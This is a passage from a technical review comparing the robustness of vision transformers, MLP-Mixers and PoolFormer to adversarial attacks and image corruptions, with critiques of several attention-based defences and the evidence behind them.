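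| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | PGD, no penalty | PGD, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVTec AD (industrial) | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA (industrial) | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| BTAD (industrial) | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

The penalty raises scores by 8 to 11 points under attack and lowers them by 1 to 3 points on clean images. The gains are similar for locating the anomaly within the image. The finished method scores nearly the same under AutoAttack as under PGD (70.8 against 71.1 on MVTec AD), so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the result. A penalty five times as strong did worse on all four datasets, on both clean and attacked images, which Nafez and colleagues attribute to an unstable loss.

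This is good evidence that the penalty helps adversarially trained anomaly detectors, but the theory behind it is much less convincing. Nafez and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse of the attention matrix to estimate how large an input perturbation must be to produce a chosen change in the output. The pseudo-inverse's largest eigenvalue is 1 if each token attends only to itself, and they argue that it is usually larger otherwise, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation. But when attention is perfectly even, which their penalty rewards most, every entry of the matrix is $1/n$. That matrix is its own pseudo-inverse and its largest eigenvalue is also 1, so by this measure perfectly even attention is no safer than attention that doesn't spread.

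They also derive only an upper limit on the perturbation the attacker needs, and raising that limit doesn't rule out a smaller perturbation that works. As with average pooling, spreading the weight doesn't protect against a shift that all the tokens share.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, examined how much the weights themselves can move. If $p$ is one row of attention weights, the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ turns small logit changes into weight changes. They proved that its norm is at most

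$$p_{(1)}\big(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\big)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. The norm reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens have half the weight each. It is small both when one token has nearly all the weight and when many tokens share it evenly, so on this account concentrated attention can be stable too.

However, this norm measures changes in the weights relative to the total change in the logits, and a perturbation of the whole image can change all the logits at once. The next table gives the largest first-order effect on the output from changes in the weights alone, assuming half the tokens have the value 1 and the other half have −1.

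| Attention | Norm | Output change, every logit may move by 0.1 | Output change, one logit may move by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% and 1% on two tokens | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 50% each on two tokens | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Equal over 196 tokens | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.0005 |

Spreading attention over 196 tokens protects well against an attacker who can move only one logit. But if the attacker can move all of them, it protects no better than a 50/50 split between two tokens, even though the norm is a hundred times smaller. Spread attention should therefore help most when only a few patches are damaged.

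The figures for concentrated attention are also too optimistic, because they hold only for very small changes. For example, logits of 60 and 50 give the first token 99.995% of the weight, and the derivative there is almost zero. But lowering the first logit by 6 and raising the second by 6 gives the second token 88% of the weight. PGD gets little gradient through such concentrated weights, so it might never find this change. A model with very concentrated attention could therefore appear robust under PGD when it isn't. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a useful check.

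### Perturbations confined to a few patches

Other attacks change only a few patches, often by much more than 8/255. Average pooling over 196 tokens gives each patch 1/196 of the weight, and a convolution spreads a patch's influence only to nearby positions in each layer. In self-attention, an attacker can alter the patch's key and so raise its weight at every position. A logit of 7.5 is enough to give the patch 90% of the weight if the other 195 logits are zero.

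A perturbation to one patch does the most damage when many tokens attend to that patch. If all 196 tokens attend only to it, moving its value by one unit moves every output by one unit, so the total Euclidean change is $\sqrt{196} = 14$ times the original. If each token attends only to itself, the same perturbation moves only one output, by one unit. Each token's attention is equally concentrated in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the tokens attend to the same patch.

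*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) shows that attackers can exploit this in trained ViTs. The ViTs tolerated naturally corrupted patches better than CNNs did, but were more vulnerable to adversarial ones. Attention gave little weight to the naturally corrupted patches, but an attacker could make it focus on the adversarial ones. This fits the two-token example, in which the same mechanism damps one perturbation and amplifies another.

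Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, uses attention to target a single patch. ViTs again did worse than CNNs, though the ranking depended on how many pixels the attack changed and how strongly. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues attacked the attention logits directly, making the queries of many tokens attend to one key that the attacker controls.

Gu and colleagues proposed dividing the logits by a temperature, a constant larger than one. A temperature of 2 would reduce the logit of 7.5 to 3.75 and cut the patch's weight from 90% to 18%. However, the attacker can respond by making the key longer, since only normalisation and the weight matrices limit the logit in ordinary attention.

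### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the squared distance between query and key:

$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Expanding the square gives $2q_i \cdot k_j - \|k_j\|^2 - \|q_i\|^2$. The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a dot product with a penalty for long keys, and a key gets the most attention when it matches the query.

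They also had to use the same matrix for queries and keys, because distance-based attention with separate matrices isn't Lipschitz. They proved that with both changes, and with a value matrix partly tied to the query matrix, the Lipschitz constant is finite for inputs of any size and grows no faster than $\sqrt N \log N$ for $N$ tokens.

The shared matrix also limits how much attention an adversarial patch can draw, which Kim and colleagues don't discuss. Each token's query equals its own key, so its distance to itself is zero and no other token can have a higher logit. A single adversarial patch can therefore draw at most half of another token's attention, though nine patches together could still draw up to 90%.

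Kim and colleagues tested the design on character-level language modelling and checked whether the layer could be inverted. They did not test it against adversarial attacks. The design lost little performance. With a fixed learning rate, the best dot-product model had a test loss of 1.017 and the best distance-based model 1.008. The distance-based models trained with up to 18 layers, while the dot-product models failed to train with more than 10. These results show that the design is practical, but not that it makes an image classifier harder to fool.

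Distance-based attention is a form of kernel regression, a statistical method that averages data points, giving closer ones more weight. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) note in *QUEST* that Elliptical attention, a design from 2024, builds on this interpretation. It replaces the ordinary distance with $(q_i-k_j)^\top M(q_i-k_j)$, where the matrix $M$ makes some directions count more than others.

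Robust statistics suggests changing the average as well as the weights. One extreme value can shift an average by any amount. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, the mean is 2.6, while the median is still 1. But if an attacker raises all five values by 0.1, the mean and the median both rise by 0.1. An attention layer that used something closer to a median should therefore help more against a few corrupted patches than against a small perturbation of the whole image.

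### Keys of fixed length

QUEST keeps the dot product but scales every key to length one, written $\bar K$, and drops the usual division by $\sqrt d$:

$$A = \text{softmax}(Q\bar K^\top)$$

An ordinary attention logit is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, divided by $\sqrt d$. The query's length controls how sharply its token's attention is focused. The key's length affects how much attention its token receives from all the others, and Govindarajan and colleagues remove it so that no token can "steal attention globally". The logit then cannot exceed the query's length.

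This limits a patch attack without preventing it. The attacker can still turn the key towards a query, and a query of length 7.5 could give that key 90% of the weight. But one key can't point towards many different queries at once, so it should be harder to capture every token's attention.

Govindarajan and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny with the DeiT recipe three times for each kind of attention. QUEST raised average clean accuracy from 72.6% to 73.4% and lowered ImageNet-C error from 55.7 to 55.0. These are probably plain error rates that aren't divided by AlexNet's, because Mao and colleagues measured an mCE of 71.1 for nearly the same network. If so, standard attention retains 61.0% of its clean accuracy under corruption and QUEST retains 61.3%, so the gain on corrupted images is about what we would expect from a slightly better classifier.

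Govindarajan and colleagues also tested other normalisations. Normalising the queries instead of the keys gave an error of 55.3. Normalising both and multiplying by learned constants gave between 56.4 and 58.1, depending on the constants. These versions control the logits more tightly than QUEST but are less robust to corruption than standard attention. Govindarajan and colleagues think these versions make the model less flexible, because all the tokens in a head must focus equally sharply.

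They also tested the problem of long keys on a small artificial task with a misleading shortcut that worked for about half of the training examples. When standard attention failed, the keys of the tokens that revealed the shortcut had grown longer during training, which drew attention to those tokens. Across all training settings, QUEST learned the correct rule in 58% of runs, the highest rate of the methods tested. This supports their account of why training goes wrong, but defending a trained network against an attacker's perturbations is a different problem.

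Govindarajan and colleagues report that QUEST also improves robustness to adversarial attacks. A white-box attack adapts to this defence automatically, as long as the attacker computes gradients through the normalised keys. Those gradients may still be uninformative, a problem AutoAttack is meant to detect.

### Limits and penalties on sensitivity

A more direct approach is to calculate a bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant and divide the layer's output by it. Kim and colleagues did this with distance-based attention:

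$$f(X) = \frac{F(X)}{K_F}$$

where $K_F$ is the bound for the original layer $F$. The language models became clearly worse at the same depth. With two layers, the test loss rose from 1.168 to 1.246, though it came down to 1.029 with sixteen.

Dividing each attention layer by its bound greatly tightens the guarantee for a whole network. For a distance-based layer with 197 tokens and 64-dimensional heads, the formula by Kim and colleagues gives a bound of about 24 times a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor is 1, adding the skip connection gives 25 per layer, and twelve layers give $25^{12}$, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$. With the division, each layer and its skip connection give 2, and twelve layers give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Both totals leave out the feed-forward networks. Even 4,096 is a very weak guarantee for a classifier, although the true sensitivity may be far lower than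 the bound.

One can also limit the logits. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) divides each logit $s_{ij}$ by a number $c(X)$ calculated from the input:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{c(X)}$$

With a suitable $c(X)$, attention becomes Lipschitz even for unbounded inputs. The logits no longer keep growing with the inputs, so the attention weights also stay more even. The method was developed for graph neural networks and its proof concerns the attention layer, so it doesn't by itself establish robustness to image attacks.

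Yudin and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict limit. They proved that the sensitivity of one attention head near the input $X$, written $\|J\|$, satisfies

$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\|\,\max_i\big\|\text{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top\big\|\Big)$$

where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $p_i$ is one of its rows. The two parts in the brackets correspond to the two terms of the derivation. Constraints on the weight matrices shrink $\|W_V\|$ and $\|A\|$. Their own method, JaSMin, adds a training penalty on the softmax part, summed over heads and layers.

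JaSMin reduced the sensitivity of the whole model and improved its scores under adversarial attack on CIFAR images and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The softmax part is small when attention is either very even or very concentrated, so the penalty could push attention toward either extreme. If training makes attention concentrated, part of the gain could come from vanishing gradients, so tests with gradient-free attacks matter more for JaSMin than for a limit on the weight matrices.

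### Robustness tokens

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, left the attention formula alone and changed what it attends to. They append ten learned tokens $r$ to the patch tokens of a finished model and train only those ten, with the model's weights frozen. Training maximises

$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x_{\text{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's features and $\cos$ measures how closely two sets of features align. The first part keeps the features of clean images the same, and the second brings the features of attacked images back to the clean ones. It took 1,600 images and about 200 training steps.

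In the first layer, the new tokens' values don't depend on the image, so they contribute nothing to the first term of the derivation. If they receive 30% of the attention, only 70% of the weight remains on values the attacker can change. In later layers, the new tokens have already attended to the image, so this protection is less clear.

Pulfer and colleagues suggest that the tokens also work by restoring extremely large activations to normal. Large transformers have a few of these, and attacks seem to disturb them. The evidence is one image per model. The tokens restored the activations in DINOv2, but in OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they seemed to raise them above normal. The features still recovered in OpenCLIP, so restoring the activations can't be the whole explanation.

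The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three sizes of DINOv2. PGD takes 30 steps at 8/255.

| Model | Clean, without tokens (%) | Clean, with tokens (%) | PGD, without (%) | PGD, with (%) | AutoAttack, without (%) | AutoAttack, with (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 80.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 0.5 | 29.5 |
| Base | 83.4 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 46.4 |
| Large | 85.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 | 62.9 | 1.8 | 60.1 |

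These gains would be remarkable for so little training, but the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. Pulfer and colleagues computed every perturbation on the model without the new tokens, then applied it to the model with them. They call this a white-box attack because the attacker knows the original weights, but in the usual terms only the columns without tokens show a white-box attack, while those with tokens show a transfer attack. AutoAttack also ran on the unprotected model, so its results have the same problem.

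The perturbations are also milder than 8/255 suggests. Pulfer and colleagues kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, at 40 decibels or more. This limits the root-mean-square change to about 2.55/255, so most pixels can't change by the full 8/255.

The defence relies on keeping the tokens secret. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens, since training is quick, and use them to compute a better attack. They suggest varying the number of tokens and the layers that receive them. An attacker who obtained the real tokens could compute gradients through the protected model. Accuracy would then probably fall well below the figures in the table, because the tokens are trained only on perturbations computed without them.

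## Is a network that mixes tokens with an MLP less robust?

MLP-Mixer is an image classifier that keeps most of a ViT but has no self-attention. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) designed it to show that an accurate classifier needs neither attention nor convolution. If attention makes ViTs robust, a Mixer should be noticeably easier to fool.

### How MLP-Mixer works

A Mixer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token with a single learned matrix, just as a ViT does. In Mixer-B/16, the base size with 16-pixel patches, the tokens form a table $X$ with 196 rows (one per patch) and 768 columns (one per channel). Each of the twelve layers then performs two steps:

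$$U_{*,c} = X_{*,c} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\text{LN}(X)_{*,c}\big) \quad \text{for every channel } c$$

$$Y_{p,*} = U_{p,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\text{LN}(U)_{p,*}\big) \quad \text{for every patch } p$$

The second step is the ordinary feed-forward network of a ViT. The first step replaces attention. It takes the values of one channel at all 196 positions and passes them through a small MLP with 384 hidden units, so any patch can influence any other within one layer. All 768 channels share the same $W_1$ and $W_2$, which, unlike attention weights, stay fixed after training. (The nonlinearity $\sigma$ still makes a patch's influence depend somewhat on the image, because it lets some hidden units through and suppresses others.)

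The Mixer also has no positional embedding, and doesn't need one because $W_1$ has separate weights for each position. It averages the tokens at the end instead of using a class token. It has 59 million parameters, compared with 86 million for ViT-B/16. Nearly all of that difference comes from the token mixer, because attention at this width has about 2.4 million weights per layer, while the MLP across positions has 0.15 million.

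Switching DeiT-Ti from a class token to average pooling nearly doubled its accuracy under PGD. If a Mixer matches a ViT under attack, part of its score may therefore come from the pooling.

Mixers also overfit more. When trained on ImageNet alone with the same kinds of regularisation, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached 79.7%, although Tolstikhin and colleagues found that the two models had almost the same training loss.

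### White-box attacks

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked published, normally trained models in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. Their test images came from a 2017 NeurIPS competition on adversarial attacks and use the ImageNet categories. They ran PGD for 20 steps. The table shows the share of images misclassified, so lower is better, and includes only the models trained solely on standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1K).

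| Model | No attack (%) | PGD, 0.1/255 (%) | PGD, 0.3/255 (%) | PGD, 1/255 (%) | FGSM, 1/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.4 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 99.5 | 89.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 20.8 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 97.1 | 70.3 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 61.6 |

At a radius of 0.3/255, Mixer-B is about five points better than ViT-B, and both are far better than ResNet-50. At 1/255, PGD succeeds against all three on more than 96% of images, so that radius is too large to distinguish their robustness.

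Benz and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they also count images that the model misclassified before the attack. If we count only images that the model first classified correctly, and assume that the attack didn't correct any errors, the rates at 0.3/255 are 63% for ViT-B, 58% for Mixer-B and 85% for ResNet-50, which leaves the models in the same order.

The correction for clean error matters more at 0.1/255, where Benz and colleagues report that ViTs and Mixers can be less robust than CNNs. Mixer-L has a higher error rate than ResNet-50 under this attack (41.1% against 35.8%), but its error rate was already 13 points higher before the attack. Of the images each model first classified correctly, the attack fools Mixer-L on 26% and ResNet-50 on 31%.

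FGSM exaggerates the Mixer's advantage. Mixer-B leads ViT-B by 14 points under FGSM at 1/255 but by less than one point under PGD.

Two other attacks, C&W and DeepFool, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured by Euclidean length. C&W needed a larger perturbation for ViT-B than for Mixer-B (0.408 against 0.375), while DeepFool needed a smaller one (0.308 against 0.339). For ResNet-50, C&W needed a perturbation of 0.371, about the same as for Mixer-B. Together, the white-box results show no clear difference between the ViT and the Mixer when both are trained on the same data.

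### Why Shao and colleagues rank ViTs higher

Shao and colleagues concluded that ViTs are more robust than MLP-Mixer. They used an attack radius of 0.001, close to the 0.3/255 in the other study. Under 40-step PGD, ViT-B/16 had 48.9% accuracy and Mixer-B/16 had 41.9%. Under AutoAttack, they had 39.8% and 34.5%, respectively.

Their ViT had the advantage of pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K, while the Mixer was trained only on ImageNet-1K. But this probably isn't the full explanation, because Benz and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 with that pre-training, and PGD at 0.3/255 fooled it about as often as it fooled Mixer-B (63.6% against 63.4%).

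The stronger attack doesn't explain the different rankings either, since the ViT's lead shrinks from 7.0 points under PGD to 5.3 under AutoAttack. Differences in the checkpoints or image preparation may matter more. The pre-trained ViT-B/16 has 75.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet in one study and 81.4% in the other, so the studies probably didn't use exactly the same setup. They also attacked different images.

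The ranking also depends on which ViT is used. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary DeiT-B that Shao and colleagues tested did 14 points worse than the Mixer, while a DeiT-B trained with distillation did 8 points better.

Their frequency test suggests a clearer difference. When they applied only the high-frequency part of a perturbation with a radius of 0.01, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy, the Mixer 6.7% and a ResNet-50 variant 3.3%. The Mixer seems to depend on fine detail almost as much as a CNN does.

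However, that test may have used different attacks on the Mixer and the ViT. The Mixer's results for the unfiltered perturbation are identical to its AutoAttack scores, while the ViT's match its PGD scores. If the filtered results also come from different attacks, the comparison is unfair to the Mixer. Benz and colleagues provide some independent support. They filtered the images rather than the perturbation, and the Mixers' accuracy changed in much the same way as the CNNs'.

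### Attacks without the model's gradients

Benz and colleagues also ran attacks that don't use the target's gradients. In these tests, the ViTs, unlike the Mixers, were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so we can't credit a ViT's lead to attention alone.

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts with a perturbation that already fools the model and tries to shrink it. On 100 images, the final perturbations had an average length of 3.98 for ViT-B, 1.97 for Mixer-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images reached only 1.85, so extra data doesn't always help much, but a fair test would still need the ViT without pre-training.

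Another attack, Bandits, estimates the gradient by querying the model. It succeeded on 91% of images for ViT-B, 94% for ResNet-50 and 87% for Mixer-L, but only 41% for Mixer-B. Nothing else in the study suggests such a large difference between the two Mixers. The 41% could be a misprint or a failed run, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

To test transfer attacks, Benz and colleagues computed perturbations on one model, using seven small FGSM steps and a radius of 16/255, and applied them to the others. Perturbations from ResNet-50 raised the error of ViT-B from 9.3% to 17.7% and of Mixer-B from 13.8% to 28.4%. Perturbations from ViT-B raised Mixer-B's error to 48.8%, but ResNet-50's only to 31.7%. The Mixer therefore seems to share more weaknesses with the ViT than with the CNN, perhaps because it cuts the image into the same patches as the ViT.

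However, transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) hid part of the input to each Mixer layer while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation fitted the source model less closely. This improved transfer to ResMLP, a related network, by up to 38%. Their perturbations also fooled CNNs more often than perturbations computed on DenseNet, itself a CNN. A low transfer rate from a Mixer may therefore mean only that the attack overfitted to that Mixer.

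### One pattern for every image

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image, which makes it more practical but normally harder to find. Benz and colleagues computed one for each model, at 10/255, and tested it on all the others. The table compares the resulting error rates with those from ordinary transfer attacks.

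| Perturbation from | Mixer-B, new perturbation per image, 16/255 (%) | Mixer-B, universal, 10/255 (%) | ViT-B, universal, 10/255 (%) | ResNet-50, universal, 10/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.8 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 45.7 | 95.6 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.3 | 96.3 | 15.2 | 26.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.9 | 95.7 | 13.5 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4 | 95.4 | 12.2 | 91.9 |

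Universal perturbations make both Mixer-B and Mixer-L fail on more than 95% of images, whichever model the perturbation came from. Benz and colleagues call Mixers extremely vulnerable to these perturbations and say they have no clear explanation.

Strangely, a perturbation tailored to each image using ResNet-50 leaves Mixer-B with 28.4% error, while a smaller pattern from the same ResNet-50 that isn't tailored to any particular image gives 95.4%. The source of the untailored pattern also makes almost no difference to Mixer-B, whose error stays between 95.3% and 95.7% for patterns from ViTs and CNNs. The error of ViT-B and ResNet-50 depends heavily on whether the pattern came from a similar network.

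Fixed mixing weights might seem to explain this. Leaving out normalisation, a pattern $\delta$ changes the input to the first layer's hidden units from $W_1x$ to

$$W_1(x+\delta) = W_1x + W_1\delta$$

and the added term is the same for every image. With attention, the mixing weights change from image to image, so the pattern's effect varies more. But a convolution has fixed weights too, and ResNet-50 resists most patterns from ViTs and Mixers. Fixed weights also can't explain why a pattern optimised for a ResNet should suit a Mixer so well.

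Alternatively, almost any fixed pattern of this size might push a Mixer towards the same few labels. That would explain why the pattern's source hardly matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the Mixer's moderate results on ordinary noise and blur. The experiment may also contain an error. If the code for this one test didn't scale pixel values the way Mixers require, they would fail on nearly every image regardless of the pattern.

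Running the same code with no pattern, and then with a random pattern of 10/255, would help to decide between these explanations. If the error were already near 95% with no pattern, the fault would be in the set-up. If only the random pattern raised it that far, Mixers would have a real weakness, but it wouldn't take an attacker to expose it.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) also tested universal perturbations, at 1/255 to 4/255, and found a small ViT more robust than the CNNs and hybrid transformers tested. It didn't include a Mixer, so its result supports only the ViT side of the comparison. The finding about Mixers needs independent confirmation before it counts as evidence against mixing tokens with an MLP.

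### Noise, blur and weather

On ImageNet-C, Benz and colleagues measured 47.0% accuracy for Mixer-B, 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 58.9% for ViT-B. Mixer-B and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the Mixer's lead on ImageNet-C may come at least partly from its training. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained their ImageNet Mixers with RandAugment and other strong regularisation, which standard ResNet-50 training doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues gained at least five points on ImageNet-C just by training ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe. ViT-B again had larger-scale pre-training.

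Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, removed most of these differences by training all three kinds of network from scratch on ImageNet, with the same basic image preparation and no strong augmentation. Mixer-B/16 did worst by far, with 66.4% accuracy on clean images and 33.8% on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16 reached 74.6% and 46.6%, and ResNet-152 reached 78.5% and 50.0%.

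They then repeated the training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces overfitting. Mixer-B/16 gained 11.0 points on clean images and 15.0 on corrupted ones, more than either of the others. This brings several models close enough in clean accuracy for a fair comparison:

| Model, with sharpness-aware training | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
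| ResNet-50 | 25 | 76.7 | 46.5 | 60.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 59 | 77.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 | 78.1 | 53.0 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 44 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 65.3 |

The Mixer is about as robust as we would expect a ResNet with the same clean accuracy to be. ViT-S/16 has the same patch size as the Mixer and little more than a third of its parameters. It is only 0.7 points more accurate than the Mixer on clean images but 4.2 points more accurate on corrupted ones. The ImageNet-C figures average over 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15.

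This is better evidence for attention than the comparisons between published checkpoints. The two networks still differ in width, positional embeddings and pooling, but none of these obviously explains the difference in robustness. Average pooling slightly improved DeiT-Ti on ImageNet-C, so the Mixer's average pooling should help it, and the Mixer can use patch positions without an embedding.

Smaller patches widen the difference. Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raised Mixer-B's clean accuracy by 1.6 points but its accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.1. The same change raised ViT-S's clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its accuracy on corrupted images by 2.6. With 784 patches instead of 196, a Mixer has to learn many more fixed weights between positions, and these may fit clean images too closely.

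Chen and colleagues suspected that the softmax keeps attention from overfitting in the same way. When they removed it from ViT-B/16, the training loss fell from 0.65 to 0.56, but clean accuracy dropped from 74.6% to 70.5%. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that fixed weights are harmful. Attention without a softmax still computes its weights from the image, and they report no corruption results for that network.

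*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 published models at two of ImageNet-C's five severities. Mixer-B had an average error of 65.5%, the same as ResNet-50. DeiT-Ti had 60.1%, although it has a twelfth of Mixer-B's parameters and slightly lower clean accuracy (71.9% against 72.5%). This also suggests that mixing tokens with an MLP is less robust than mixing them with attention, but the evidence is weaker because the models were trained differently.

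They also measured shape bias, by showing the models images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Mixer-B chose the shape in 36.9% of the cases where it chose either, compared with 26.2% for ResNet-50 and 49.1% for ViT-B. Morrison and colleagues found that models with more shape bias were generally more robust. The Mixer doesn't fit that pattern well, because it has more shape bias than ResNet-50 but handles corruptions no better. Swin-T doesn't fit either, because it has slightly less shape bias than ResNet-50 and far lower error on corrupted images.

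### Patches, global mixing or attention?

How a network divides the image seems to affect its robustness to small adversarial perturbations more than whether it has attention. The table groups some of Shao and colleagues' normally trained models by these two features.

| Model | Self-attention | Tokens come straight from 16-pixel patches | AutoAttack at 0.001 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | yes | 39.8 |
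| DeiT-B | yes | yes | 20.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | no | yes | 34.5 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | yes | no | 27.7 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | yes | no | 20.8 |
| Swin-S | yes, in windows | no | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | no | no | 15.9 |

The Mixer is more robust than DeiT-B and every transformer in the table that doesn't take its tokens directly from large patches. It is also more robust than all the CNNs in the study, the best of which kept 21.6%. A normally trained network therefore doesn't need attention to be more robust than these CNNs. The Mixer and the ViT both have large patches, global mixing, layer normalisation and a grid that stays the same size throughout, and any of these could explain their robustness.

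Global mixing alone can't be enough for robustness, because T2T-ViT also has it in its main blocks. Large patches may help by limiting how much fine detail the network learns, but the Mixer is sensitive to high frequencies, which makes this explanation doubtful. Training a Mixer and a ViT with several patch sizes and attacking both with AutoAttack would separate the effect of patch size from that of attention.

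Benz and colleagues suggest another possibility, that CNNs are fragile because they detect the same features at every position. They trained three small networks to distinguish one image of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. The C&W attack needed a perturbation of length 12.6 to fool the CNN, 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. It covered the CNN's image with repeated stripes, but drew mainly one stripe in the centre for the fully connected network. The fully connected network has no attention, yet by this measure it was almost as robust as the ViT. The researchers acknowledge that two training images are very little evidence, but the result fits the Mixer's performance under attack.

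Later MLP designs could make the test cleaner. ResMLP replaces the two-layer MLP across positions with a single linear layer, so it mixes positions the same way for every image. *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone* (2021) reports that this simpler step loses little accuracy. ResMLP also replaces layer normalisation with a learned rescaling, according to the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), so comparing it directly with a ViT would still change both the mixing and the normalisation. gMLP adds a gate that carries information between positions, as *MLP-GAN for Brain Vessel Image Segmentation* (2022) describes. Because the gate multiplies features by values computed from the image, gMLP falls between a Mixer and a transformer. If gMLP handled corruptions as well as a ViT of equal clean accuracy, the ViT's advantage over a Mixer on corrupted images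 would more likely come from adapting to the image than from attention in particular.

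## What happens when attention is replaced by pooling, convolution or a state-space layer?

Average pooling is about the weakest token mixer that can replace attention. Yu and colleagues chose it for this reason when they built PoolFormer, which they used to support their claim that the MetaFormer block matters more than the mixer inside it.

### PoolFormer

Write $T_{i,j}$ for the token in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. PoolFormer averages the tokens in a $K \times K$ window around it and subtracts the token itself:

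$$T'_{i,j} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{(p,q)\,\in\,\text{window}} T_{p,q} \;-\; T_{i,j}$$

The mixing step subtracts the token from the average because the residual connection adds it back afterwards. Apart from normalisation, the two together apply a slight blur. With $K = 3$, suppose one channel of a token is 9 and the same channel is 0 in its eight neighbours. The average is 1, the mixing step outputs −8, and the residual connection brings the result to 1.

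PoolFormer-S24 reaches 80.3% on ImageNet with 21 million parameters, against 79.8% for DeiT-S with 22 million. Yu and colleagues also tried other mixers in the smaller PoolFormer-S12:

| Token mixer | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | 74.3 |
| Random matrix, never trained | 11.9 | 75.8 |
| Average pooling | 11.9 | 77.2 |
| Depth-wise convolution | 11.9 | 78.1 |
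| Pooling, then a linear layer across positions in the last two stages | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| Pooling, then self-attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 81.0 |

Removing the feed-forward networks instead reduced accuracy to 5.7%, and removing the residual connections reduced it to 0.1%. These results support the claim about the block, although attention still gives the best result in the table and uses over a third more parameters.

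PoolFormer shrinks its grid in four stages using convolutions with overlapping windows, which also pass information between patches. This helps explain how it reaches 74.3% without a mixer. In *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, Yu, Si and colleagues (2022) took the attention out of a network laid out like DeiT-S, which lacks most of this extra mixing. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.2%. Adding a convolutional stem raised it to 75.4%, so a few early convolutions can recover much of the accuracy lost by removing attention.

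It is still unclear whether PoolFormer is robust. Nobody seems to have published its accuracy on ImageNet-C or under attack, and the 2022 follow-up reports only clean accuracy for an improved PoolFormer. If PoolFormer turned out to be fragile, its layout could contribute as much as the pooling, because PoolFormer-S12 has 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks in its four stages, the same layout that made DeiT-Ti much easier to attack.

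### Convolution and attention in the same block

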